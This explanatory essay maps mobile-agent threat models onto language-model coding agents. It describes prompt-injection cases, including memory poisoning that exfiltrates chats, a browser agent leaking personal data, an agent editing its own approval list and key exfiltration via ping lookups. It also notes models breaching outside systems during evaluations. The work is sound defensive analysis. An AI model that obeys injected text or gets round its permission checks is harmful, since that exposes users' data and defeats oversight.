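# Mobile-code threat models applied to language-model agents that run code

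## Mobile agents, their hosts and the two classic threats

Mobile code is a program that one computer sends to another, which then runs it. In the 1990s the best-known example was the Java applet, a small program that a web browser fetched from a web server and ran on the visitor's machine. The everyday example now is JavaScript in web pages. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the practice back to the 1960s, when people at remote terminals submitted programs to a central computer. The report is mainly about mobile agents, which are programs that move between computers while running and take their code and state with them. The computer and software that run an agent are its host, which NIST calls the agent platform.

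A computer that runs a stranger's program is at risk because the program may read files it shouldn't or use up the machine's resources. The program and its owner are also at risk when it runs on a stranger's computer, since whoever controls that computer can read the program, change it or feed it false data. Researchers on mobile agents in the 1990s treated these as separate problems, and found decent answers to the first but few to the second. Both problems have returned with language-model agents, which call tools in a loop to carry out a user's task and write, download and run code as they go. With these agents, it is less obvious what counts as the agent and what counts as the host.

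### What travels with the program

*Security for Mobile Agents*, a 1996 MITRE Corporation paper by Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, describes the kind of task people had in mind for mobile agents. A travel agency writes an agent that looks for flights. A customer sends it to United Airlines' server, where it queries the flight database and stores the results. It then moves to American Airlines' server, queries again, picks a flight, makes the reservation with the airline it has chosen and returns to the customer. The customer's computer is the agent's home platform, the host from which it starts.

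Such a trip requires more than the agent's code. A running program also has the current values of its variables, a program counter that marks the next instruction, and an execution stack that records unfinished function calls. Systems differ in how much of this they send, and Jansen and Karygiannis distinguish three cases. When a browser loads an applet, only the compiled code travels from server to browser, and the applet starts from the beginning on every machine. Aglets, a system that IBM Japan built on Java, also sends the values of the variables, but not the program counter or stack. A flight-search agent in Aglets would reach American's server with United's fares in memory but would have to restart, so its programmer must write code that works out from the stored values what remains to be done. Sumatra, from the University of Maryland, also moves the running thread (one line of execution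 within a program), so the agent carries on from where it stopped.

In *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007) call mobility strong when the execution state moves with the code, and weak when the program has to restart on arrival, even if some data came with it. Aglets has weak mobility by this definition. The degree of mobility affects security because a host along the route can read or change anything that travels.

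Carzaniga and colleagues also sort designs by where the code and the resources (mainly the data the task needs) are at the start, and by where the code runs.

| Design | Code starts with | Resources are with | Code runs at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server | the server | the server | the server | a service that returns a document when given its identifier |
| Remote evaluation | the requester | the remote machine | the remote machine | a database query, or a PostScript document that a printer executes |
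| Code on demand | the remote machine | the requester | the requester | JavaScript in a web page |
| Mobile agent | the requester | the remote machine | the remote machine, to which the running program moves itself | the flight-search agent |

Mobile agents, in the last row, attracted the most excitement but saw the least use. A list at the University of Stuttgart counted 72 mobile agent systems in 2000, yet the field's main conference met for the last time in 2002, and in 2007 Carzaniga and colleagues could find virtually no real-world application. By then, code on demand had become the ordinary way to deliver an interactive web page. Carzaniga and colleagues think security was arguably the primary reason mobile agents failed, though they also blame the difficulty of building, predicting and updating programs that move between hosts. They had worked in the field, but they warn that their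 paper is largely personal opinion with some anecdotes, so their explanation is only informed testimony.

### The loop of a language-model agent

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out these actions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post about its coding agent Codex, describes the harness as the logic that coordinates the exchanges between the user, the model and the tools.

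Suppose a user wants a fix for a failing software test. The harness assembles the model's input from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, so the user doesn't write the exact text that the model receives. The harness sends this text to the model, over the network in the case of Codex. The inference path consists of the services between the harness and the model, including the model provider and any router that forwards requests. The model returns either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives it an input, such as a command that runs the tests. The harness carries out the command on the execution machine, the computer on which the agent's commands and generated code run. It then adds the output to the text and sends the longer text to the model. This repeats until the model replies without making another tool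 call.

A model's context is all the text it has before it at a given step. Every model has a context window, which limits the combined length of input and output. OpenAI notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and use up the window, so the harness also has to manage what stays in the context.

The parts of the loop can run on different machines and have different owners. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company first put the harness, the session log and the execution environment in a single container. Customers then wanted Claude to work on resources inside their own private networks, which was awkward because the harness was designed on the assumption that everything it used was in the same container. In the later design, the harness calls the execution environment like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string of text.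 The model can also come from elsewhere. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex harness is not tied to one model because it connects to models through an open interface.

Tool results return as text, so they enter the same context as the user's request. They include web pages, source files and error messages, any of which a stranger may have written. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of its single-container design, in which the code Claude generated ran alongside access credentials. An injected instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the credentials could then start new, unrestricted sessions.

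### Authority and the parts that enforce it

Authority is what a program is able and permitted to do, such as read a file or spend money. It usually comes from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the program makes a request and whose rights it uses. Farmer and colleagues divide the check on a request into authentication, which works out which principal made it, and authorization, which decides whether to grant it given the principal, the operation and the access rules for the thing requested. Authorization therefore depends on correct authentication, which is awkward for mobile agents. Carzaniga and colleagues count at least four candidates for the identity behind one agent: its developer, the signer of its code, the person who dispatched it and the host it visited last.

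Isolation, or sandboxing, means running code where it can reach only what someone has given it. A program that can reach nothing can do nothing, so some component, such as a reference monitor, has to decide what access to allow. Jansen and Karygiannis require three properties of a reference monitor: it checks every access and no program can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test. NIST still uses this definition, and CSF Tools' copy of *AC-25*, an entry in NIST's later catalogue of security controls, lists the three properties in nearly the same words.

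The trusted computing base includes more than the monitor. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms of a system, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce its security policy. In practice, a component is "trusted" if its failure would break the security guarantee, whether or not anyone has good grounds for relying on it. For a browser that runs an applet, the base includes the Java runtime, the operating system and the processor. It excludes the applet, and the guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the applet does.

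### Four threats and three assumptions

Jansen and Karygiannis sort threats by who attacks whom, which gives them four categories.

**Agent against platform.** A visiting agent may pose as another agent, exhaust the platform's resources or access data without authorization. On a shared server, for instance, it might read data that an earlier agent left in a cache. A programming error can tie up a server as thoroughly as a deliberate attack.

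A platform may attack an agent by posing as a different platform, refusing to run it, delaying it, spying on it, or altering its code, state or messages. Farmer and colleagues point out that in the flight-search case, American's server could secretly raise the United fares in the agent's memory, and the agent would then book with American.

**Agent against agent.** Agents that meet on the same platform can deceive, flood or tamper with one another, and can later deny that a transaction took place. One agent might pose as a well-known vendor and persuade another to hand over credit card numbers. This category overlaps with agent against platform, because many of the platform's services, such as its directory, are also agents.

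**Outsiders against the system.** The attacker comes in over the network or attacks the underlying operating system. Someone who intercepts an agent's purchase order can resend it several times, so that the agent's owner buys more than intended. Jansen and Karygiannis also include attacks by an agent on an agent at another platform, and by one platform on another, because they see both as working mainly through communications.

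They do not claim that any of this was new in kind. Running a program from an unknown floppy disk had always been risky, and mobility created more opportunities for abuse. They group countermeasures under only two headings, the protection of platforms and the protection of agents, which correspond to the two classic threats.

NIST withdrew the report by Jansen and Karygiannis on 1 August 2018, saying that present-day technology is "significantly more complex than the environment treated in this publication". The report is still a clear source for the concepts, but it is not current guidance, and its remarks on particular products describe the software of 1999.

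Its analysis also rests on three assumptions, which Jansen and Karygiannis say most agent systems of the time shared. One is that an agent trusts the home platform where it begins to run, so the model does not cover cases where someone has taken over that platform.

Another assumption is that the home platform, and any other platform trusted equally, is securely implemented, with no exploitable flaws or trapdoors, and does not behave maliciously. This combines two assumptions, since a well-meaning operator can run badly written software. It was optimistic even in 1999, as later in the same report Jansen and Karygiannis expect design and programming errors to keep causing problems for the developers and administrators of mobile agent systems.

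The remaining assumption is that public-key signatures are available. A signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching one. Anybody with the public key can then check that a file came from the holder of the private key and hasn't been changed since it was signed. Certificates tie public keys to names, and revocation lists identify certificates that are no longer valid. A signature on a program shows where it came from and that it is intact, but not that it is safe. Jansen and Karygiannis complain that many users had already begun to treat a signature as a reason to trust the software, with consequences that could be "disastrous".

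### Why a host can prevent what an agent can only detect

Jansen and Karygiannis observe that measures to protect the platform emphasise active prevention, while measures to protect the agent tend towards detection, in the hope that the risk of discovery will deter a dishonest host. They write that an agent is "completely susceptible to an agent platform".

The reason is that the host is in place before the agent arrives and executes each of the agent's instructions. The agent must go through the host to open a file or a network connection, and the host can refuse, so the host is a natural place for a reference monitor. The agent has no equivalent place for one, because any defence it carries, such as a check on its own memory or a routine that encrypts its results, is more code for the host to run. A hostile host can skip the check, or run it and falsify the result. The host is therefore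 always part of the agent's trusted computing base, while the agent can be kept out of the host's.

The sender also has little chance of inspecting the host first. Farmer and colleagues consider a utility program that would run on the remote machine and compare its software with a known good copy. But the machine's owner could have tampered with the utility too, so a second utility would have to check the first, and so on without end. Checking the agent's answer afterwards usually fails as well, because a sender who already knew the right answer would not have needed to send the agent. Farmer and colleagues also list several guarantees that no agent can expect on a host its sender does not trust, including the secrecy of a key that the agent carries.

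If the author has signed the agent's code, the next host or the home platform can detect any change to it. Tampering with state is harder to detect, because state is supposed to change on the way. A signature made at home covers the code, data and state that left home, but not what the second host added before the agent reached the third. Jansen and Karygiannis say there was no general way to detect malicious changes to the agent's state during execution. The host might run a modified virtual machine that produces wrong results, and the agent could not detect this. Each further stop makes it harder to establish which host was responsible. Detecting tampering also does not help against eavesdropping, since a host can copy the agent's data without changing anything.

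Some research did aim to prevent harm to the agent outright, for example by encrypting a function so that the host could compute with it without learning what it was. In 1999 this idea was promising, but only for limited classes of functions. A sender could also prevent the harm by keeping the agent away from untrusted hosts, but the agent would then lose much of its mobility.

A host can in principle prevent harm from an agent, but actual hosts fell short of this. Java in 1999 gave a host no way to limit the processor time or memory a program used, so an applet or agent could still bring the machine to a halt. A reference monitor can stop only what its rules forbid, and it needs accurate information about the agent it is checking.

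Farmer and colleagues give an example of an attack on an agent's state. A security team sends an agent to collect the list of running processes from a suspect machine and return with it. The agent carries the addresses of both machines in its variables. The suspect machine swaps the two addresses, resets the program counter and sends the agent back. The agent then collects the home machine's process list and delivers it to the attacker. Its code is unchanged, so a check of the code's signature would find nothing wrong. The suspect machine has used its attack on the agent to attack the home machine as well. Signing the addresses would have prevented this version of the attack, but values that have to change during the trip cannot be protected that way. Farmer and colleagues therefore want the receiving host to examine an agent's state as well as its code before granting any authority, though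 they concede that this test has to be written separately for each application.

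## Which party plays which role when a language model writes the code

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The harness runs on the developer's laptop. The agent's commands run on an execution machine, which may be the same laptop or a container the developer's company rents from a cloud provider. The model runs elsewhere, and the harness reaches it through an API router, which forwards requests to a model provider.

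The agent runs the test. The error message names a library, so the agent opens a public issue page where users discuss the same failure and anyone with an account can comment. One comment recommends a package that works around the bug, and the agent installs it. The agent then searches a collection of known errors through a tool server, a program that offers functions to agents. Another company runs this server. The model writes a patch and a short script to check it. The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, runs the script, and the test passes.

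The customer in the flight search had to worry about two airlines. The developer depends on the people who comment on the issue, the author of the package, the tool company, the router, the model provider and perhaps a cloud provider, and any of them could be careless or hostile. The right protection against each party depends on its role, and it is not obvious who fills some of the roles from the 1990s here.

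### Assigning the classic roles

Farmer and colleagues describe a system in which each host runs an arriving agent through an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions. The agent has an author, who wrote its code, and a sender, who dispatched it. The author signs the code, and the sender can also sign it together with everything else that will stay fixed during the trip.

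| Role | Flight search | Test repair |
|---|---|---|
| Author | the travel agency | the vendor for the harness; a stranger for the package; the model for the commands, patch and script |
| Sender | the customer | the developer, who may see few of the commands before they run |
| Code | the agent's program | the harness, the package, everything the model writes for the shell, and perhaps the text that steers the model |
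| State | fares found so far, program counter, stack | the context, the files on the execution machine, and any memory the harness keeps between sessions |
| Interpreter | the agent interpreter on each server | the model, which turns text into tool calls, and the shell, which runs commands |
| Host | each airline's server | the provider's machines for the model, the execution machine for the shell |
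| Home platform | the customer's computer | the laptop that runs the harness |

The package is easy to classify because it is mobile code in the old sense, with an author who could have signed it before the agent fetched it. In the terms of Carzaniga and colleagues, installing it is code on demand, sending a command from the harness to a rented container is remote evaluation, and calling the tool server is ordinary client-server interaction. The repair involves no mobile agent in the strict sense, because no running program moves itself anywhere.

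Signing is harder to apply to generated code, because nobody can sign a command before it exists. In the flight search, the travel agency finishes and signs the program before it travels. In the test repair, the vendor can sign the harness and the developer can sign the request, but the model writes the patch and the script later, after reading the issue page. The provider could sign each response as it goes out, which would prove which model wrote the script but not whose text the model was following.

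One substitute is to attach permission to each action after the model has proposed it. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls. When a person approves a call, the gate stores a digest, a short fingerprint of the tool's name and its exact arguments, and ties it to the session. By default the approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. If any argument changes, the digest no longer matches and someone has to approve the call again. The approval plays roughly the same role for a generated command as the author's signature did for a mobile agent's code. However, somebody has to judge the action while the agent waits, or write a rule beforehand that covers it.

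The context takes the place of the mobile agent's state. The model has no program counter, so at each step it infers from the whole context what remains to be done, much as an agent in Aglets had to infer its progress from stored values. In the flight search, American's server could push the agent into a different branch by advancing its program counter. Anyone who can get text into the context can try to redirect a language-model agent in a similar way, without controlling any machine.

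Farmer and colleagues also apply their remedy, signing fixed values, to the flight search. Without it, United's server could raise the number of seats to reserve at American's cheap fare from two to 100. American would then treat its flight as full, and later customers would have to book with United. The developer's request is also a fixed value, and a harness can easily keep it intact. But the model reads the request in the same text as the issue comment and may not follow it, so a fixed limit helps only if something other than the model enforces it.

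For the parts that do change, Farmer and colleagues relied on the receiving host to check the agent's state, a check they call state appraisal. They had variables such as fares and addresses in mind. A language model's context may be a long mixture of prose, program output and code, and it is hard to see how a host could test that exactly.

State can also outlive the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 attacks on real agents. In one, an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the Memories feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

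Splitting interpretation between the model and the shell changes who is host to whom and puts both classic threats in one loop. In the flight search, one server both interpreted the agent and held the resources it wanted. In the test repair, the model chooses commands but cannot open files, and the shell, which can, only runs them. The execution machine is the host for a generated command, so the old methods for protecting a host from a visiting program apply. For the developer, the provider and the router are in the position of American's server, because they could return a tool call of their own choosing.

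Farmer and colleagues advise that an agent make its critical decisions on a neutral, trusted host, such as the customer's own. A coding agent usually makes nearly every decision on the provider's machines instead, and only the execution happens closer to the developer. Running the model on the developer's own machines would restore the arrangement that Farmer and colleagues recommend.

Chu (2026) makes a more general claim about confused roles in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers. Chu attributes every attack on tool execution in those papers to one cause, principal trust inversion. The term fits the issue-page example, where a commenter has no rights on the developer's laptop, yet the agent may act on the comment with the developer's rights. The evidence is weaker than the word "every" suggests, because Chu alone classified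 the papers and the search left out vendor advisories and most industry reports, where flaws in the harness itself tend to appear.

### Is text that steers an agent a kind of code?

In one of the 11 attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues review, a user asked ChatGPT Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, to look into a GitHub issue. The agent clicked a link in the issue to a supposed tool, which opened a page that the attacker controlled. Text on that page directed the agent to a settings page on another website, where the user was already logged in. The agent copied the user's personal details and pasted them into a box on the attacker's page, which captured them at once. The attacker used text where an attacker in the 1990s would have used a malicious program.

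Cases like this suggest an argument that text from strangers needs isolation, because text that steers an agent is code and code from strangers needs isolation. If the argument works, the protections built for applets should carry over to issue pages.

The claim that steering text is code is partly right. Christodorescu and colleagues liken several of the attacks to code injection after a buffer overflow, in which an attacker's input overruns the memory set aside for it and the processor executes the input. But a shell runs a command whoever wrote it, while a model may refuse an instruction or follow only part of it. Zhang and colleagues ran attack scenarios on two harnesses without their gate. In 46 runs whose text exposed the attack's story, the agent carried out the attack 12 times, refused 24 times and did the legitimate work without the harmful step 10 times. In 52 runs that used routine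 wording and hid the attack in the structure of the files, it carried out the attack 23 times and refused 9 times. The scenarios differed between the two groups, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. In both groups, the text behaved like a program that runs only some of the time, and an attacker can try again by posting another comment.

The more serious problem is that nobody can identify the steering text in advance. Ordinary computers can separate code from data in hardware, with the operating system marking a region of memory as writable or executable but not both. The nearest equivalent for a model is a rule that it follow no instructions in text the harness has tagged as data. Christodorescu and colleagues find this too strict, because an agent has to learn from documentation how to call an unfamiliar tool. A less strict rule ranks the system's instructions above the user's,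 and the user's above anything in tool results. Developers train models to respect this ranking, but attackers still get past it.

Even perfect separation would not fully protect an agent, because text can influence it without containing an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues point to tool descriptions whose sample calls bias the agent's later calls. In the test repair, a comment might read "version 2.3 of this package fixed it for me". The comment contains no instruction to ignore, but it may determine which package the agent installs. If "code" means any input that affects what the machine does, everything useful on the issue page is also code.

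The premise about strangers' code is sound, but it requires less than it seems to. Programs that load plugins, such as operating-system kernels, code editors and browsers, usually run the new code inside a boundary that limits what it can reach. Browsers have the most elaborate boundaries, with rules on where scripts may come from and which data they may read. Even so, Christodorescu and colleagues consider dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches further code while it runs, still a hard problem, and Android's developers discourage it.

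They compare dynamic code loading with an agent taking up new instructions as it works. An agent asked to summarise an issue may find that the issue depends on another and summarise both, which most users would welcome. Prompt injection works by the same mechanism. They distinguish the two cases by where the new input came from and how far it changes the task.

Christodorescu and colleagues themselves describe where the comparison fails. A browser normally fetches a script from an explicit address over an encrypted connection, while an instruction in a model's context has no reliable mark of its source. A browser can also sandbox a script, but no such boundary exists inside a model, and training a model to rank its instructions gives only probabilistic protection. Finally, a website's owner decides which code to include, whereas an agent's user often gives an incomplete task and wants the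 agent to find the rest. In the test repair, nobody chose the comment that recommended the package.

A sandbox lets code run but limits what it can affect. The equivalent for a comment is to let the model read it but limit what the model's resulting actions can affect. The comment and the developer's request share one context, so unless some form of provenance tracking can tell their effects apart, the limits must cover everything the agent does after reading the comment. Once an agent has read strangers' text, its later actions therefore need the limits that a careful host would put on strangers' code. The agent must also be able to edit the project and install software to make the repair, and someone has to decide how much authority to give it.

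### Trust, policy and the place of enforcement

Besides the problem of agents taking up new instructions, Christodorescu and colleagues name three difficulties in applying classic security to agents. One concerns the trusted computing base. Their example of a sound one is the no-execute bit, a hardware marking that stops the processor from ever running anything in a region of memory, whatever an attacker writes there. If an agent's safety depends on a model that has learned to refuse harmful actions, the model is part of the trusted computing base, but it refuses only with some probability. They compare this to building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works most of the time.

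A language model that acts as the reference monitor and blocks forbidden requests only most of the time is a poor guarantee. If it blocks 99% of them and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts gets at least one through with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, the probability is about 95%. Real attackers can do better than blind repetition by using search and optimisation methods to find inputs that look harmless and still get through. No one can prove that a language model will enforce a rule on every input. Removing the random sampling from the model's output would not fix this, because the attacker would still need only one input that gets through, and that input would then work every time.

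Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences are impossible when the trusted computing base includes a model, and they recommend that designers use deterministic information from outside the model. In the test repair, if the harness asks the model whether a command is safe, the model is part of the trusted computing base. If a fixed rule instead blocks every write outside the project folder, the files outside it stay safe even if the model is wrong. The agent must not be able to change that rule. An injected instruction could make Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, edit its own settings file and add the attacker's commands to the list that ran without approval.

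Somebody also has to write a fixed rule, and an agent needs a new one for each task. An Android developer chooses permissions for an app that does a set job, and an analyst can check them against the app's code, but an agent has no fixed program to analyse. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Clearing the context and working out fresh permissions is safe, but the agent loses what it had learned. If the agent keeps the context, something has to work out the new permissions while the context already contains a stranger's text.

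The test repair has this problem within a single request. When the developer types the request, nobody knows that the repair will need a new package. That need emerges from the issue page, so either the rules allow installations from the start or something has to relax them because of a stranger's comment. Policy languages make limits easier to state and enforce. Christodorescu and colleagues report that one of them, Progent, cut the success rate of attacks in benchmark tests from 41.2% to 2.2% in one case. Either a person or a language model can write Progent's policies, but if a model writes them, the trusted computing base again includes the model's judgement.

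The remaining difficulty is where to enforce a rule. Requests have a clear meaning at some of the boundaries between an operating system's layers, as when an Android app asks a protected service for access. Agents often have no such boundary. Some browser agents work by clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would be nearly meaningless. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, therefore applies its rules to the browser's HTTP messages to websites, which capture what the clicks accomplish. CaMeL and FIDES create a boundary by having the model first write a program for the whole task, which ordinary analysis methods can then examine. This works only where the agent's tools have well-defined meanings.

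A shell is awkward in this respect because it is hard to tell from a command's name what the command will do. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran `ping` without approval. `ping` checks whether another computer responds, and it has to look up that computer's address first. An instruction hidden in a code file could get the agent to read a secret key and put it in the name to look up, and the lookup would then deliver the key to the attacker. A rule covering all outgoing lookups would have caught this, whichever command caused the lookup. But a monitor at that level has only the name to go on, which isn't enough to determine whether the lookup has anything to do with the repair.

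### Whom recent designs trust

AGATE and the runtime described in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) both take permission decisions away from the model, so each has to trust the software that makes those decisions instead. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines that kind of software with an auditing tool called ClawAudit. The three works have different lead authors who share the surname Zhang.

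| | AGATE | Agent libOS | ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | a gate that checks tool calls in existing harnesses | a runtime that holds an agent's permissions and carries out its operations | a search for flaws in an agent runtime's source code |
| What it relies on | the gate, its adapters and records, the operator's declarations, and the harness parts that intercept calls and deliver approvals | the runtime, the human who approves, the configured providers, the Python interpreter, the storage and the operating system | public security advisories and the files that their fixes changed |
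| What it distrusts | the model's claims, tool descriptions, returned content, skills and messages from other agents | model output, skills, generated code, repository contents and remote data | the runtime's own prompt builder, parser, tool dispatcher, skill loader, memory writer, network client and permission gate |
| What it leaves uncovered | effects that the harness does not expose to the gate | what trusted recipients do with data, and escapes that only a kernel-level sandbox would stop | the model's judgement, and flaws that appear only when the program runs |

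AGATE's central rule is that text cannot grant permission. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to refund two invented orders if a standing authorization existed, and otherwise had to ask for confirmation. The attacker wrote in a file that the user had approved such refunds indefinitely. When the operator had declared no tools in advance, the gate denied the refund call because a claim in a file does not count as approval. When the operator had broadly allowed the refund tool, the call already had permission, and the only remaining safeguard was a separate check on the origin of the copied data. Across 12 such business tasks, the permission check denied 11 calls when no tools were declared and 5 when 22 were. These figures count denials rather than attacks stopped, and nobody measured whether the agent could still finish honest work with no tools declared.

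In a mailbox task, the data check denied a call, but a later call with rewritten parameters reached a simulated tool for permanent deletion. The check also denied calls in 6 of 11 harmless file tasks.

AGATE also allows for a hostile sender, whereas the flight search example assumes the sender is honest. Zhang and colleagues consider a user who issues harmful tasks in a company where a separate operator has set the rules. If the developer in the test repair example works for such a company, the gate can hold the developer to those rules. A developer who works alone is both user and operator, so that protection disappears.

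Agent libOS separates what an agent can ask for from what it may do. The model sees a list of tools, and the list can grow when the agent loads a skill, which is a bundle of instructions and tools, or writes a tool of its own. Its permissions over existing resources do not grow with the list. Zhang states the condition for an operation as a conjunction. For a process $p$ and a request $r$:

$$\text{live}(p) \land \text{cap}(C_p, r) \land \text{ceiling}(M_p, r) \land \text{policyOrHuman}(p, r) \land \text{budget}(p, r) \land \text{primitive}(r)$$

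A process can use a resource only if all of the following conditions hold. The process must be running and must hold a capability, a grant of particular rights over a particular resource, that covers the request. The request must fall under any ceiling set for the task, and a fixed policy or a person must approve it. Enough of the budget must remain, and the request must pass through one of the low-level functions that touch the resource. A person's approval therefore cannot make up for a missing capability. If the issue comment had recommended a skill, loading it would have changed the agent's instructions and tools but not its rights over the developer's files.

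In a test of 33 tasks, Zhang's runtime produced no unauthorized effects and no wrongful denials (0 of 119 for each). A further 42 runs used real models. Zhang does not claim that the results hold beyond the one configuration tested. The runtime is not designed to stop hostile text from changing the model's plan, and it does not contain everything it starts. For example, a local tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, may run as native code under the host's own account.

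Both designs need a harness or runtime that works as intended, but Zhang and colleagues documented many vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and that can use the shell, files, browser and stored credentials. Every component of such a runtime has the full privileges of the user who starts it, so no internal boundary stops a fault in one component from affecting the rest. From 602 security advisories that OpenClaw's repository published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, they kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable source code. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity. The largest class was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories. An agent like OpenClaw plays the role of the home platform, which Jansen and Karygiannis assumed had no exploitable flaws.

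These flaws would remain even if the model refused every dangerous request. In one advisory, the runtime copied the name of a workspace folder into the system prompt, so whoever chose the name could write part of the model's instructions. In another, the runtime put a Telegram address into an error message, which could leak secret information.

Finding such flaws automatically is difficult. Zhang and colleagues wrote detection rules from 229 older advisories and tested them on 217 newer ones. Semgrep, a commercial code scanner, found 21.7% of the newer flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the added rules. CodeQL, which analyses how parts of a program relate, went from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous, because an alert anywhere in a file changed by the fix counted as a detection. On the current OpenClaw code, each scanner produced more than 3,400 alerts. They inspected 25 from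 each and judged 3 correct, so they describe the rules as an aid to auditors that is too noisy for routine use. The rules also miss mistakes that look like correct code, such as a blocklist with a missing entry. This evidence comes from one program, and a heavily examined project may accumulate more advisories than an equally flawed one that nobody examines.

OpenClaw is also one of the three harnesses to which Zhang and colleagues connected AGATE. The gate depends on OpenClaw to pass it each call, deliver genuine approvals and protect its files. In the AGATE measurements that used OpenClaw, the gate only recorded what it observed and could not block calls. In one case, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished and was missing from the records.

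## When the code the model writes is untrusted

In the test repair, the model writes a patch and a short script to check it, and the shell runs the script before anyone has read it. Knowing which company trained the model doesn't help the developer much, because the same model can write sound code in one session and harmful code in the next. It is safer to treat the model as an unknown author.

Code the model writes can do harm for several reasons. The model may make a mistake, such as writing a clean-up step that deletes the wrong folder. An outsider may have steered it through prompt injection. Or the model may act outside its user's wishes with no attacker involved. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations, OpenAI in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anthropic in a disclosure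 that the Anadolu Agency covered in July.

The computer that runs the code can treat it as untrusted whichever of these reasons applies. Jansen and Karygiannis described a similar situation in 1999. Organisations used design reviews and independent testing to keep bad code out, but a platform for mobile agents had to run outside programs that nobody in the organisation had reviewed. A generated script also arrives unreviewed, even though the developer asked for it. Of the parties in the test repair, the model as author comes closest to the classic malicious agent. The computer running the script has the same advantages over it that a host in the 1990s had over a visiting agent.

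Some older mobile-code protections depend on who wrote a program or where it has been. A signature identifies the author, and a path history is a record to which each host adds a signed entry so that the next host can decide whether it trusts the earlier ones. A script that a model wrote a second ago has not passed through any other hosts, and knowing its author is little help in judging its quality. Jansen and Karygiannis also suggest that a trusted reviewer could sign code after examining it, but they add that good security reviews had proved hard to get quickly. An agent that writes a new script every minute would make timely review much harder.

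Other protections depend only on what the code does or could do. They work the same way whether the author is careless, hijacked or hostile, so they carry over best to generated code.

### Confining a program's memory

In the early 1990s, applications such as the database system POSTGRES let users add modules, and a fault in a module could corrupt the whole application. The usual remedy was to run each module as a separate process with its own hardware-protected memory. But a call between processes took 100 to 1,000 times as long as an ordinary function call, even in highly optimised systems. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) proposed leaving the module in the application's memory and changing its machine code so that the module could write and jump only within its own region.

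An address on a 32-bit machine is a number of eight hexadecimal digits. Suppose the host reserves for the module's data all the addresses that begin with 20, and the module tries to write to 0x40001234. Two extra instructions before the write correct the address:

$$(\text{0x40001234 AND 0x00FFFFFF}) \text{ OR } \text{0x20000000} = \text{0x20001234}$$

The AND clears the first two digits and leaves 0x00001234. The OR puts 20 in their place, so the write lands at 0x20001234, inside the module's own region. An address that already began with 20 is unchanged, so a program that stays within its region runs as before.

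A stray write still happens, and masking does not report it. The write may corrupt the module's own results, but it can't reach data outside the module. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a four-instruction version that checks the first digits of the address and stops the program if they are wrong. This version is slower but shows a programmer where the fault is.

A hostile program could try to skip the extra instructions by jumping straight to the write. To prevent this, Wahbe and colleagues reserve a few registers (the processor's small internal storage slots) for those instructions, and every risky write takes its address from one of these registers. The rest of the program can't change them, so they hold a safe address wherever the program jumps.

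Before the module runs, a verifier scans its machine code and rejects it if any risky write or jump lacks this treatment. The prototype used a modified compiler to insert the extra instructions, but nobody has to trust that compiler, because the verifier checks its output. This makes the method suitable for generated code, since the verifier needs only the program and would work the same way if a language model had produced the machine code directly.

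On a DECstation, the masking slowed a set of C programs by 4.3% on average. A call between regions took about 1.1 microseconds, while a round trip between two processes through the operating system's own channel took about 205 microseconds. In POSTGRES, the masking slowed four database queries by 1.7% to 5.7%, and Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate processes would have slowed them by 19% to 39%.

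These figures cover writes and jumps only, so the module could still read all of the application's memory. When Wahbe and colleagues masked reads as well, the average slowdown on the DECstation rose to 21.8%. For an agent, protection without read masking would often be inadequate, since a script that can read a secret key may be able to pass it on.

The technique is now widely used under other names. *Segue & ColorGuard* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) describes WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs that browsers can run, as one such system. WebAssembly adds a base address to every read and write and surrounds the program's region with unmapped memory, so that an access beyond the edge stops the program. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia) attributes growing demand for such systems to cloud services, which have to run untrusted code and switch between programs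 quickly.

However, a script that repairs a test works mostly through files and other programs, which memory masking does not control. Wahbe and colleagues recognized that if a confined module can request operating system services directly, it can close or delete files that the rest of the application needs. Their prototype therefore replaced each direct request with a call to trusted code that determined whether the request was safe.

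### Taking away dangerous commands

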